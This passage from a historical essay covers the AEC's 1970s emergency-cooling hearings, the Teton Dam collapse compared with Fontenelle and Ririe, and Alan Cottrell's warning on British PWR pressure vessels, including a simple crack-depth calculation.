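Walker attributes the delay to several causes. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the project badly. In 1967 the AEC changed its purpose from observing a melt to testing emergency cooling, which meant redesigning the equipment. Shaw insisted on strict quality standards, and federal budgets were tight during the Vietnam War. Shaw gave the breeder reactor priority for the money he had, as the commissioners and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the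 mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while utilities were building dozens of these reactors.

Manufacturers did not press for more safety research. They considered their designs safe and thought it unrealistic that a large pipe would break suddenly and completely. Government budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research, since it was already licensing the reactors.

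In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests. They electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam blocked its path to the core, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break. The model was a poor copy of a power plant because its core was a sixteenth of the usual length and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, which gave the water fewer other routes to the core. But the AEC relied on computer calculations to judge the cooling systems of real plants, and the researchers' calculations had not predicted this result.

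Other researchers, at Oak Ridge, heated fuel rods and found that they might swell by more than 100%, which could block the flow of water between them. Industry's tests had indicated that rods would swell by no more than 60%. Manufacturers also claimed that the rods' cladding would not fail below 2,700°F, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

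The AEC tried to keep these results private while a group under Stephen Hanauer, a former ACRS chairman who had joined the regulatory staff, studied them. On 26 May 1971 the Washington Post reported the Idaho tests on its front page. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished, the commissioners issued interim criteria that every plant's emergency cooling had to meet. Walker concludes that they hurried mainly for political reasons, and that the agency lost much of its credibility as a result.

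### The hearings of 1972–73

The most persistent critics belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ford had a bachelor's degree in economics and was still in his twenties. His colleague Henry Kendall was a physics professor at MIT. Neither was a reactor engineer. They joined environmental groups from around the country in a coalition called the Consolidated National Intervenors.

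The AEC opened a national rule-making proceeding on emergency cooling on 30 November 1971, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's 1975 decision in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. This spared the AEC from arguing the issue in every local licensing case. The AEC had wanted the hearings to be advisory, but after negotiating with the intervenors' lawyers it agreed to base its ruling on the hearing record. The other parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, the reactor manufacturers and the electric utilities. Testimony began in January 1972, and by 22 August the transcript had passed 19,000 pages, with another round to come.

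The AEC did not allow the intervenors to subpoena documents or witnesses. But after their lawyer, Myron Cherry, threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the AEC released most of the internal memoranda he wanted. In one, dated 1 June 1971, two AEC reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. Rosen lost his post as a branch chief in January 1972 and became an adviser.

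Under questioning, other insiders expressed similar doubts. Norman Lauben, a member of Hanauer's group, testified that if one variable in the calculations were 20% lower, a difference within the uncertainty of measurement, systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed but conceded that Lauben understood that subject better than he did. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist whose work on fuel rods the AEC had stopped funding in June 1971, read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, had written to the AEC in December 1971 that he and his colleagues were not certain the criteria would provide reasonable assurance of effective cooling.

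Curtis Haire, who ran the safety programme in Idaho for an AEC contractor, testified at the hearings that Shaw's division reviewed his laboratory's reports before publication. The division had made the laboratory remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real plants. Haire believed the division wanted to avoid questions from the public. Shaw defended the editing, saying that reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. Haire later lost his job as head of the safety programme, though his employer denied that this was a reprisal. The chapter on Ford also cites reporting by the journal Science that between 1965 and 1968 the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5%, of the money Congress had provided for reactor safety research.

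Shaw testified that the criteria were sound, but he could not tell Ford whether an important heat-transfer formula in them applied to steady or to changing conditions. This embarrassed the AEC, but a division head's memory is weak evidence of whether a cooling system works. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, made a stronger point in a letter to James Schlesinger, who had succeeded Seaborg as chairman. He wrote that he distrusted elaborate calculations of complex situations when nobody had checked them with full-scale experiments.

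Most of these witnesses worked for the AEC or its contractors, so they were not independent advisers. They usually complained that the evidence was insufficient, a weaker claim than that the systems would fail. Kendall did not claim to know more than they did. He told the hearing that the laboratories had plenty of qualified people, and that the trouble was "that they are not heard". He and Ford could speak freely because their jobs did not depend on the AEC.

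### The ACRS speaks with one voice

The committee that had first pressed the issue took no part in the hearings. Its chairman, Siess (1972), explained why in a letter to Schlesinger of 10 January 1972, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*. The committee believed that its advice should reach the public only in written reports that "represent a consensus of the Committee", so neither its members nor its staff should take part in person.

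There were good reasons for this rule. A report that every member accepts is harder to dismiss than one expert's opinion. Members could discuss half-formed doubts without worrying that a lawyer would later quote them. And if some had testified for the critics and others for the AEC, each side would have claimed the committee's authority.

Speaking with one voice was a serious drawback in this case, because the AEC also refused to release the committee's formal review of the interim criteria. Hanauer acknowledged under cross-examination that three of the ACRS members who knew most about emergency cooling had expressed concern about the criteria. The hearing board learned of the members' doubts from an official who was defending the criteria, and nobody could ask the members how serious those doubts were. Speaking with one voice had also made the 1966 warning easier to stop, since the commissioners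 only had to persuade the committee as a body.

The committee's own history included alternatives. Several members had testified in the Fermi hearings in 1957, and the committee had survived. In 1968 David Okrent, a physicist who had helped draft the unsent letter, added comments to the committee's report on the Zion plant in Illinois. He asked for more caution in the plant's design but did not oppose the plant. Such signed comments let a committee publish a common view while showing outsiders where its members disagree.

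### The argument against confidential advice

Primack and von Hippel concluded from this and other disputes that confidential advice is weak unless it becomes public. An official who receives it can tell Congress that he consulted the best experts without mentioning that they opposed his plan. Congress and the public cannot check, so he can ignore the experts without consequence. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of their book, they argue that advisers who stay silent to protect their influence may therefore lose some of it.

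In an earlier article in Science, von Hippel and Primack (1972) gave the example of a proposed American supersonic airliner. In 1970 the project's director told a congressional committee that the government's scientific advisers saw no evidence that the aircraft was likely to do significant environmental harm. But a panel advising President Nixon had found that a very high percentage of the people affected would consider its sonic booms intolerable. The government released the panel's report eight months after it was completed, and only because a congressman fought for its release.

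One of their examples of an adviser who spoke out was Kenneth Pitzer, the chemist who had complained in 1952 that advisers were holding back the AEC. In 1968 he chaired a White House panel that warned that large underground nuclear tests in Alaska might trigger earthquakes and tidal waves. The government kept the report secret, but Pitzer helped make the panel's concerns public.

Primack and von Hippel proposed two rules. Advisers should tell the public about policies that threaten its health or welfare, and they should speak out when officials distort or suppress information that a public debate needs. They rejected the objection that an adviser owes a client confidentiality, as a lawyer does, because it treats Congress and the public as the government's opponents in court. A harder objection is that an adviser who goes public may lose access and be replaced by a "yes man". They admitted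 that this was a real dilemma but thought that people tend to overestimate their future influence.

They also wrote that they knew of no adviser who had sought publicity for an unfounded fear. But advisers in their cases seldom sought publicity, and false alarms might become more common if more of them did. Publicity can also correct advisers. The book's next chapter, *Toward an Open Advisory System*, opens with a statement by William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA. Outside scientists had criticised a leaked report by his advisers, and the agency had rejected the report's recommendation. Ruckelshaus concluded that he had to open scientific evidence and advice to cross-examination before he made a decision.

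The cooling dispute mostly supports Primack and von Hippel's argument. Private advice improved the cooling systems of new plants after 1966, but it did little to speed up the research. Soon after the Idaho results became public, Seaborg asked the White House budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist and the second chairman after Seaborg, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw and gave it to Herbert Kouts, a former ACRS chairman. Shaw left the agency a few weeks later. Primack and von Hippel attribute part of this to the critics and the rest to the change of leadership.

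### The rule of December 1973

In the autumn of 1972, before the hearings had ended, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard the cooling issue and proceed with licensing seventeen new plants. It said the country needed the plants and considered them safe enough, but the intervenors felt betrayed.

The commissioners issued their final rule on 28 December 1973. Three of its limits show how far they had moved:

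| | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any point | No figure, but the cladding had to cool before it turned brittle | 17% of the cladding's thickness |
| Share of all cladding that may react with water or steam | 1% | 1% |

The Oak Ridge experiments had shown that cladding can turn brittle at moderate temperatures if it stays hot for long enough. A temperature limit alone would not prevent this, so the final rule limited oxidation as well. It also required that the core keep a shape that water could cool, and that cooling continue for as long as the fuel needed it.

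All the manufacturers except General Electric had asked the AEC to weaken the interim criteria. The regulatory staff proposed a stricter version, which the commissioners largely adopted. When the staff proposed it, they thought some reactors might have to cut their power by as much as 20%. Kendall called the changes mostly cosmetic, because no limit could make up for the missing experiments.

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others sued to shut down or restrict twenty plants operating under the interim criteria. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in May 1975, accepting the AEC's position that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not a guarantee. The court also pointed out that if critical testimony were enough to close existing plants, an agency could hardly hold hearings on stricter standards without risking the closure of plants it had already licensed. The AEC had observed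 in its decision that none of the experts Nader relied on had called for such drastic action.

### How far the hearings split the AEC

In October 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. From January 1975 the NRC regulated civilian nuclear power, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over reactor development and nuclear weapons.

The hearings were only one cause of the AEC's split. Critics had attacked its double role since at least the Fermi case. Walker notes that President Nixon was already planning a large reorganisation of the government in 1971, and after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 both he and Congress wanted an agency devoted to energy research. But the hearings had produced sworn evidence that, under this double role, the regulatory staff had depended on Shaw's division for safety research, while Shaw had preferred to spend money on the breeder. The 1974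 law addressed that complaint directly by giving the NRC its own research office. The hearings probably did more to shape the new regulator than to cause the split.

### The Rasmussen study and the Lewis review

In 1972 the AEC had also commissioned a study of how likely a serious accident was. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it, and the NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

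His team started with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and asked at each later step whether the next safety system would work. They calculated each system's chance of failure from records of faulty pumps, valves and switches and from estimates of human error. They then multiplied the probabilities along each sequence of failures to get the chance of that accident. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core would melt this way once in 100,000 years. But if whatever broke the pipe also tended to damage the cooling system, so that it failed one time in 10, the figure would be once in 10,000 years. The result depends heavily on whether the analysts have noticed such connections.

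The team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, a hundred reactors running for thirty years would have about a 14% chance of at least one meltdown. The team also estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The study's executive summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power often repeated the comparison.

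After complaints from scientists and from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included von Hippel and Kouts. In September 1978 they reported that Rasmussen's method was valuable but that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They could not say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. They also said the executive summary described the study poorly.

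The NRC responded publicly and in writing within about four months, in January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. In 1956, by contrast, the AEC had tried to keep the ACRS's letter on the Fermi reactor confidential.

The NRC was slower to act on the Lewis group's warning that its priorities did not reflect the risks from small leaks and human error. Rasmussen's team had calculated that these contributed a large share of the total risk. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and water leaked slowly out of the reactor. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. The containment held. The two sides in the 1972 hearings had argued mainly about whether emergency water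 would reach the core after a huge break, and had paid much less attention to the possibility that operators would reduce the flow during a small leak.

### Were the critics right?

LOFT simulated its first large pipe break with a nuclear core in December 1978. The cladding stayed below 1,000°F, less than half the permitted temperature. In the 1980s German engineers built a full-scale model of the upper part of a reactor vessel and its connecting pipes, and found that emergency water got past the steam more easily than small models had suggested. No main cooling pipe has broken completely at a commercial plant, so the evidence still comes from experiments and calculations.

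In 1988 the NRC changed its rule in response to this research. The 1973 version had required manufacturers to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The 1988 version also allowed realistic calculations if the manufacturer estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The limits of 2,200°F and 17% did not change. Some plants could now justify running at higher power, the opposite of what the intervenors had wanted.

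The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in 1971 that emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail", and the later tests count strongly against that prediction. The group also said that the AEC did not know enough to be confident, and that was correct at the time. Walker writes that the open questions turned out to be resolvable with time, money and effort, but the AEC had licensed many of the plants before it did the work.

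Tests for the NRC at Argonne National Laboratory in the 2000s showed that the 17% oxidation limit was less conservative than it had seemed. Cladding absorbs hydrogen during years of use and can then turn brittle well before oxidation reaches that limit. In 2014 the NRC proposed a rule with limits that would account for the absorbed hydrogen.

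## Geologists, dam engineers and the Teton Dam, 1972–1977

The Bureau of Reclamation, an agency of the US Department of the Interior, builds dams to irrigate the dry western states. By the 1970s it had designed and built more than 300 major dams, none of which had failed, and it judged their safety itself. In February 1972 work began on the Teton Dam, a 305-foot earth dam in the canyon of the Teton River in eastern Idaho. The dam collapsed on 5 June 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Eleven people died, about 25,000 had to leave their homes, and the flood caused about $400 million in damage.

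Geologists sent a warning about the Teton Dam, but it was mainly about earthquakes, and no earthquake struck the dam. Even so, people often tell the story as one of engineers who ignored geologists.

### A warning from the Geological Survey

In 1972 a team from the US Geological Survey, which belongs to the same department as the Bureau but does not build dams, began studying the area around the dam site. The team found signs that the ground was still moving along faults in and near the future reservoir, and saw what might be another fault close to the dam, in the right-hand wall of the canyon. It also worried that the weight and pressure of a full reservoir could set off movement in the rock. In a January 1973 memo, the team wrote that "safety of Teton Dam project is of immediate concern" (Stene 1996, *Teton Basin Project*, a history published by the Bureau, citing the 1976 congressional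 hearings).

The warning lost much of its force inside the Survey. Histories of the failure describe an early draft by one of the geologists, David Schleicher, which suggested setting up film cameras to record the flood if the dam gave way. The Survey removed that passage, and months of revision followed. The Bureau eventually received a document titled "Preliminary Report on Geologic Investigation, Eastern Snake River Plain and Adjoining Mountains". *Actions Needed To Increase The Safety Of Dams* (1977), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes the document's findings on earthquakes and faults but mentions no statement that the dam's safety was an immediate concern.

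Accounts differ on when the Bureau received the warning. Stene writes that the team sent the Bureau its January memo, while GAO dates the draft report to July 1973. July is the better date for the formal warning because GAO had reviewed all the Teton files for the House subcommittee that held the hearings. Some later writers give April, which neither account supports. Before the formal warning, the geologists had discussed their study with the dam's construction engineer and with Bureau geologists in Denver.

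The Survey reasonably cut a sarcastic line about film cameras, but it also left out the danger to the dam. That omission was more serious, because an engineer who reads that a region has earthquakes may assume that the design already allows for them. A Survey official later told GAO that the Survey was not qualified to assess the Bureau's engineering decisions. That view may help explain why the Survey described the ground in its report and left the Bureau to work out what it meant for the dam.

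### What the Bureau did with the report

Bureau engineers told GAO that they already knew about the earthquakes and the faults in the reservoir area, and had designed the dam to withstand shaking. The only new information was the possible fault near the dam. They drilled one angled hole to look for it and examined the excavations, the tunnels and the canyon walls where it should have surfaced, but found no evidence of it. They thought any fault there was probably inactive, since the Survey's own work suggested that no significant earthquake had occurred there for about two million years.

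The Bureau did not reply to the report because it considered the report purely informational, and the Survey had not expected a reply. The Bureau checked the new claim with one hole and an inspection, but nobody outside the Bureau had to agree that these checks were enough.

The report had also come late, since construction was well under way by July 1973. At the hearings Congressman Leo Ryan asked whether the Bureau would ever stop a dam at that stage. Harold Arthur, its director of design and construction, admitted that it had often stopped projects before construction but had never stopped a dam once construction had started. Justice Douglas had warned of the same momentum in his dissent on the Fermi reactor.

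### How the dam failed

The canyon walls were mostly rhyolite, a hard volcanic rock full of cracks. Most of the steep cracks were less than half an inch wide, but some were several feet across. A Bureau employee explored one opening for about 100 feet in each direction. In one test, engineers pumped 450 gallons of water a minute into a drill hole for two weeks, about nine million gallons in all, and never filled it.

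The dam's core, the part meant to hold back the water, was built of windblown silt from nearby. Compacted silt lets little water through, but it is brittle and erodes easily, so the designers had to keep flowing water away from it.

A trial in 1969 showed that the upper 70 feet of rock would be too expensive to seal with grout, a liquid mixture of cement and sand pumped into drill holes. The designers decided instead to cut a deep, steep-sided "key trench" through this rock in each canyon wall and fill it with silt. Beneath the trenches, they would pump grout into the rock to form an underground barrier called a grout curtain. The Bureau had never built a key trench of this size. According to *Fontenelle Dam, Ririe Dam, and Teton Dam*, a study based on project records and interviews with former staff, the trench won an award for its cost-effective design, but the award was later withdrawn.

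The dam's safety now depended heavily on the grout curtain. The rock took more than twice as much grout as the Bureau had estimated, but nobody tested the finished curtain for leaks. The designers had considered lining the downstream side of the trench with a filter, a layer of coarser material that lets water drain away but holds the soil in place. They decided that too little water would get through to need one.

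Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues (1976), in *Report to U.S. Department of the Interior and State of Idaho*, the findings of an independent panel of engineers and geologists, concluded that the dam failed by internal erosion, also called piping. The most likely sequence was:

1. As the reservoir rose, water entered open cracks in the right-hand canyon wall and pressed against the silt in the key trench.
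2. The trench's steep rock walls carried part of the weight of the soil above, an effect called arching. This left the silt at the bottom under less pressure, so water could split it open. Water may also have slipped through where the silt met the rock.
3. The leaking water washed silt into open cracks on the downstream side, where there was no filter to stop it.
4. The hole grew back towards the reservoir until it became a continuous pipe. The faster flow then widened it until the dam above collapsed.

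The narrow trench made erosion more likely. The force of seeping water on soil depends on the hydraulic gradient, which is the drop in water pressure, in feet of water, divided by the distance over which it occurs. A drop of 150 feet of water would produce a gradient of 5 if it were spread across the trench's 30-foot base, and 50 if it all occurred across the three-foot concrete cap on top of the grout curtain.

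Nobody can be sure how the first leak got through the silt, because the flood carried away the evidence. The panel thought water pressure had very probably split the silt, but a later excavation of the surviving left side found no sign of splitting.

The Bureau had few ways to notice the leak or respond to it. Its designers were so confident that they planned no instruments to detect seepage through the dam. The main outlet was unfinished, so the staff could not quickly lower the reservoir. The Bureau had also allowed the reservoir to fill at up to four times the rate first approved. GAO concluded that these risks were unnecessary, but that nobody could know whether slower filling would have saved the dam.

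Workers saw muddy water at the foot of the dam between 7 and 8 a.m. on 5 June. Crews tried to plug a growing hole with bulldozers, but at about 11 a.m. the bulldozers began to slide into it, and just before noon the reservoir broke through.

### What the geologists had and hadn't foreseen

Instruments around the site recorded no earthquake before the failure, and the independent panel agreed with the Bureau that the immediate area was seismically quiet and that the suspected fault did not exist. The Survey's main warning therefore did not predict the failure, though it became famous because people look for warnings after a disaster. The Survey was right about landslides, one of its lesser concerns. The Bureau's *Teton Dam History* records more than 200 in the canyon as the reservoir filled and then rapidly drained, but they did not cause the failure.

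Another geologist, Shirley Pytlak, who had worked for the Bureau, came closer to the cause. In 1973 she testified in a lawsuit that conservation groups had brought to stop the dam. Time's *Teton*, an article published after the collapse, reports her warning that the dam might leak because the nearby rock was extremely porous. Arthur told Congress that she had meant the reservoir would lose water, and had not said the dam would fail. The distinction was fair, because a dam can leak safely if its designers have provided for the leaks, but Teton's designers had not done so.

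The panel found that the Bureau's own investigations had given the designers adequate knowledge of the site, including how much water the cracks could carry. This undercuts the usual lesson from Teton, that the Bureau should have listened to the geologists. A blunter letter from the Survey, sent six months earlier, would probably have led to more work on earthquakes. Under a duty to respond, the Bureau would have written a letter correctly explaining why it did not believe the fault existed.

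The designers needed someone with the knowledge and authority to ask what would happen if the grout curtain leaked. In 1965, an engineer from another agency had given the Bureau good reason to ask that question.

### The lesson of Fontenelle

In September 1965 the Bureau nearly lost Fontenelle Dam, on the Green River in Wyoming. Like Teton, it stood against badly cracked rock and relied on a narrow grout curtain to protect its core. Water leaking through the right side washed out a large part of the embankment. The Bureau opened all the outlets, the reservoir fell by nearly four feet a day, and the erosion stopped before the dam failed.

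Kenneth Lane, a senior engineer in the Army Corps of Engineers, the other large federal builder of dams, visited the site that November. In a memo to the Bureau's chief engineer, Barney Bellport, he described the failure as "piping through the earth embankment at its contact with the rock abutment". (An abutment is the natural ground against which the end of a dam rests.) This description would also have fitted the Teton failure almost exactly. Lane recommended very conservative treatment of cracked rock, with grouting under nearly the full width of the core, and said that designers must inspect the foundations at key times during construction.

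The memo had more effect in Lane's own agency. After he toured the dams of the Corps' Kansas City district, the district added filters downstream of the cutoff trenches in every dam it was designing or building. Neil Parrett, an engineer on that tour, later reviewed the design of Ririe Dam, near Teton, for the Corps' headquarters.

Bellport published a paper on Fontenelle in 1967 and concluded that "the weak spot was in the abutment and not in the embankment". He missed Lane's main point, that the danger lay where the two met. He did recommend filling reservoirs slowly where the foundations were poor, but the Bureau did not follow even that advice at Teton. By 1971 Bellport was the Bureau's director of design and construction.

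Bureau designers from those years later told interviewers that they had heard of trouble at Fontenelle but knew no specifics. Construction staff said they would have tried to change the approach at Teton if they had known. They may have said this more readily after the disaster, and they had been under heavy pressure over cost. Still, the Bureau changed none of its design or construction practices after Fontenelle.

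Lane is therefore a better example than the Survey is of an outside adviser whose advice could have saved the dam. His advice was specific, concerned the right danger, and came before the Bureau had designed Teton. But he had no standing at the Bureau, and the one official he wrote to had no duty to answer the memo or show it to the designers of the next dam.

### Ririe Dam

The Corps built Ririe Dam between 1970 and 1976, about 30 miles from Teton. It was smaller but, like Teton, had a silt core and stood in a steep canyon of cracked volcanic rock. It has performed well ever since.

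| | Teton (Bureau) | Ririe (Corps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites explored by drilling | One | Two |
| Cracks in the rock under the core | Partly sealed, mostly at lower levels | Sealed with grout or concrete |
| Drainage around the core | A layer nearly as watertight as the core | Several layers of filters and drains |
| Detailed design review | By the branch that made the design | By the district, the division and headquarters |
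| Designers' visits during construction | Three | About one a month |

The Corps gave people other than a dam's designers a real chance to object. A district designed each dam, and the regional division and then the national headquarters had to approve it. Both had experienced technical staff. Senior officials at the Bureau also reviewed designs, but not in detail, and some lacked the background to do so. GAO found that the former chief of the design division had worked mainly on steel structures.

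Geologists had little part in the Bureau's designs. They explored the site, engineers in Denver designed the dam, and a separate construction office built it. The study of the three dams criticises the Bureau's geologists for not resisting strongly when designers misread their findings. During construction, someone decided to stop sealing surface cracks above a certain height, without the involvement of the designers or the field geologists. Investigators never found out why. The Corps' Walla Walla district, which designed Ririe, knew the region's geology well and had long experience of building on volcanic rock.

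At Ririe, the Corps had the foundation dug under a separate contract before it began building the dam, and the rock was worse than expected. It then took a year to redesign the dam, partly because of an on-site review by headquarters, and spent more than $4 million extra on a project it had expected to cost $11 million. At Teton, managers concentrated on keeping costs low, and staff later recalled constant reminders of the tight budget. In 1974 somebody proposed spraying concrete on the walls of the key trench, which would have helped seal the cracks, but managers rejected the idea and left no record of their reasons.

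Comparing two dams can't prove that review made the difference. The Bureau had built hundreds of dams by its usual methods without a failure, and Ririe held back much less water than Teton. Ririe also doesn't show that outside advisers are essential, because the known reviewers of its design worked for the Corps and so were not fully independent. They did have technical experience, positions separate from those of the designers, and the power to withhold approval.

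### How often each agency used consultants

According to the study of the three dams, the Corps regularly used outside consultants and the Bureau rarely did. GAO's figures agree with the study, although some readers have taken its report to mean that neither agency had much independent review. GAO examined five Bureau projects on which construction had started or finished, and consultants had reviewed the overall design of only one. Consultants had advised on or reviewed seven of the nine Corps projects it examined.

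The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, because the Corps' figure includes advice as well as full design reviews, and the samples are small. But the difference between one in five and seven in nine is large, and GAO stated that the Corps used consultants more often.

GAO criticised both agencies because neither required outside review. The Corps told its engineers that they "may" use consultants on important or complex projects, which left the choice to the people whose work the consultants would examine. Other organisations were stricter, including the Federal Power Commission, which required private companies that wanted to build major hydroelectric dams to hire an independent board to review the whole design.

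### Reforms after the collapse

More than five groups investigated the failure, including two that the Interior Department set up to find its cause. The independent panel, whose members came from outside the Bureau, blamed the design for failing to protect the core from erosion. The department's own group reached the same conclusion in *Failure of Teton Dam* (Eikenberry, Arthur and colleagues, 1977), even though it included Harold Arthur, who was still in charge of the Bureau's designs. The group also found that early design notes had listed many potential problems, but that no document explained how the designers had resolved them or why they had chosen one solution over another.

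In January 1977 the Bureau announced that independent consultants would review the designs of all its future major dams. GAO supported the change but noted that by April the Bureau had not yet written it into its instructions. GAO recommended that the Bureau make outside review a formal rule and that the Corps require it for every storage dam that could endanger the public. The reviewers were to examine the site investigation, the instruments and the emergency plans as well as the design.

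GAO also recommended that the agencies send these consultants technical concerns from outsiders, along with the agencies' replies. Under that arrangement, engineers outside the Bureau would have seen both the Survey's report on Teton and the Bureau's reasons for dismissing the fault. More importantly, they would have been reviewing the grout curtain and the key trench at the same time.

In April 1977 President Carter ordered every federal agency concerned with dams to review its safety practices. By 1980 the Bureau had adopted the changes the investigators recommended. It later created a Dam Safety Office and began to study how each dam might fail, in addition to doing the traditional calculations. Much of the money and effort has gone into older dams with poor protection against seepage. In the late 1980s the Bureau built a concrete wall down through one of them, Fontenelle, and into the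 rock below.

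## A British metallurgist and the reactor pressure vessel, 1974–1987

Kenneth Lane sent his warning about cracked rock to one official at the Bureau of Reclamation, who missed its main point. In Britain in 1974, a committee of Parliament received an equally specific warning about steel from Sir Alan Cottrell, a metallurgist who was the government's chief scientific adviser from 1971 to 1974. He questioned whether the steel vessel around the core of a pressurised water reactor (PWR) could be trusted not to break suddenly. In 1987 the government approved a PWR at Sizewell in Suffolk, on terms that included much of what he had asked for.

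### The generating board's plan

Britain's nuclear power stations used British-designed gas-cooled reactors. A small prototype of the newest type, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, had run since 1963, but by May 1974 the full-size stations were years late and none had produced electricity. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state-owned utility for England and Wales, wanted to switch to the American PWR, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core.

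The board's ambitions had grown quickly. In a parliamentary debate on 2 May 1974, the MP Ronald Brown compared two statements by its chairman, Arthur Hawkins (Hansard, 1974). In August 1972 Hawkins had expected to start only three new stations by 1980, one of them probably nuclear. In December 1973 he wanted eighteen nuclear stations, with 36 reactors, by 1983.

The reactors he wanted would each generate about 1,250 megawatts of electricity, and no PWR of that size was yet in service. Eric Varley, the energy secretary, told MPs that American PWRs of more than 500 megawatts had run for a total of about ten reactor-years. That record provided almost no evidence about the safety of the vessels, because even if each one had a 1 in 10 chance of bursting every year, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing no failures in ten reactor-years.

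The vessel mattered so much because it had no backup. If a pipe broke, emergency pumps could refill the vessel, but if the vessel split open, it might not hold the water, and flying pieces might break the containment building. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels*, a 1965 letter to the AEC's chairman, the US reactor safety committee (ACRS) had pointed this out and noted that designers of containment buildings generally assumed that a sudden, large rupture of the vessel was "incredible". Britain's newer gas-cooled reactors had concrete vessels held together by many separate steel cables, so the failure of one cable would not be a disaster. Varley said many people would see a return to steel as a backward step.

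### What Cottrell told Parliament

The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology held a short inquiry into the board's plan during the winter of 1973–74. Arthur Palmer, the MP who chaired the sub-committee that took the evidence, later said some members had heard "only by chance" that Cottrell had written a paper on the subject. They asked for it and made it public. Palmer doubted it would have come to light otherwise.

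Cottrell knew the subject unusually well. His doctoral research was on welding, he had published experiments on radiation damage in metals in the 1950s, and he had helped develop a standard way of measuring how far a crack opens before metal breaks. His memorandum to the committee explained how a crack that inspectors had missed during manufacture could later spread through a vessel under stress.

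He set conditions for the vessel that engineers could meet and inspectors could check. He did not tell MPs that the vessels would fail or that Britain should reject the reactor. As the MP David Howell summarised his position, the vessel would need rigorous standards of manufacture and quality control, and operators would need to examine it thoroughly and repeatedly with ultrasound, which detects cracks by sending pulses of sound through the steel and picking up the echoes.

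Some politicians took a harder line than he did. John Cunningham, a member of the committee, said the paper "confirmed the worst fears of many people". Edward Gardner reported that a constituent, a scientist at a nuclear fuel works, would not live within 50 miles of an American reactor.

The committee concluded that the CEGB had not made its case. The Press (1974), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the committee had urged the government to persist with British technology. In its report, the committee also said that supporters of the American design had to prove it safe beyond all reasonable doubt. No reactor could pass that test if it were taken literally, because nobody can prove that a steel vessel will never break. In practice, engineers had to show that a dangerous crack was very unlikely to exist and that inspectors would very probably find it if it did exist.

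### How deep a crack can be

Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack. Engineers describe the effect with a quantity called the stress intensity, K. For a simple crack it is roughly:

K = σ × √(π × a)

Here σ is the stress in the metal and a is the depth of the crack. The crack runs when K reaches the steel's toughness, which laboratories measure by breaking samples that already contain cracks. Rearranging the formula gives the depth at which this happens:

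a = (toughness ÷ σ)² ÷ π

Because of the square, halving the toughness cuts the tolerable depth to a quarter, and so does doubling the stress.

Gardner told MPs that a PWR vessel was about 15 feet wide and held water at about one ton per square inch, or 15.4 megapascals (MPa). The stress in the wall of a cylinder is approximately the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall's thickness. For a wall 8.5 inches (215 millimetres) thick, which is typical of a large PWR, the stress is about 165 MPa.

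The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a cautious reference curve showing how the toughness of vessel steel rises with temperature. Toughness is 59 MPa√m (the unit for stress intensity) at the steel's "reference temperature" and reaches a maximum of 220 about 60°C above that. Neutrons from the core gradually embrittle the steel, especially if it contains a lot of copper, by raising its reference temperature. The table assumes a reference temperature of –20°C for new steel and 60°C for badly embrittled steel.

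| Condition of the vessel wall | Toughness (MPa√m) | Stress (MPa) | Crack depth at which it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old steel at its working temperature, about 290°C | 220 | 165 | 566 mm, far more than the wall's thickness |
| New steel cooled to 60°C | 220 | 165 | 566 mm |
| Embrittled steel cooled to 60°C | 59 | 165 | 41 mm |
| Embrittled steel cooled suddenly to 60°C, which doubles the stress | 59 | 330 | 10 mm |

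A hot vessel could therefore tolerate a very deep crack, even when old. The danger comes when cold emergency water reaches an embrittled wall. The inner surface cools first, and the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking freely, which adds to the stress just when the steel is least tough. In the worst case in the table, a crack less than half an inch deep would spread.

The example is cruder than a real safety analysis. It treats the stress as uniform, although the extra stress from cooling is greatest at the surface. A crack that starts there may stop when it reaches hotter, tougher metal. A large pipe break would also release much of the pressure. The worst combination is a sudden chill while the pressure stays high or rises again, and American regulators were still working on it in 1982. That March the chairman of the NRC asked the ACRS to critique his staff's work on the problem,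 preferably before the staff published their plan.

### The Marshall group

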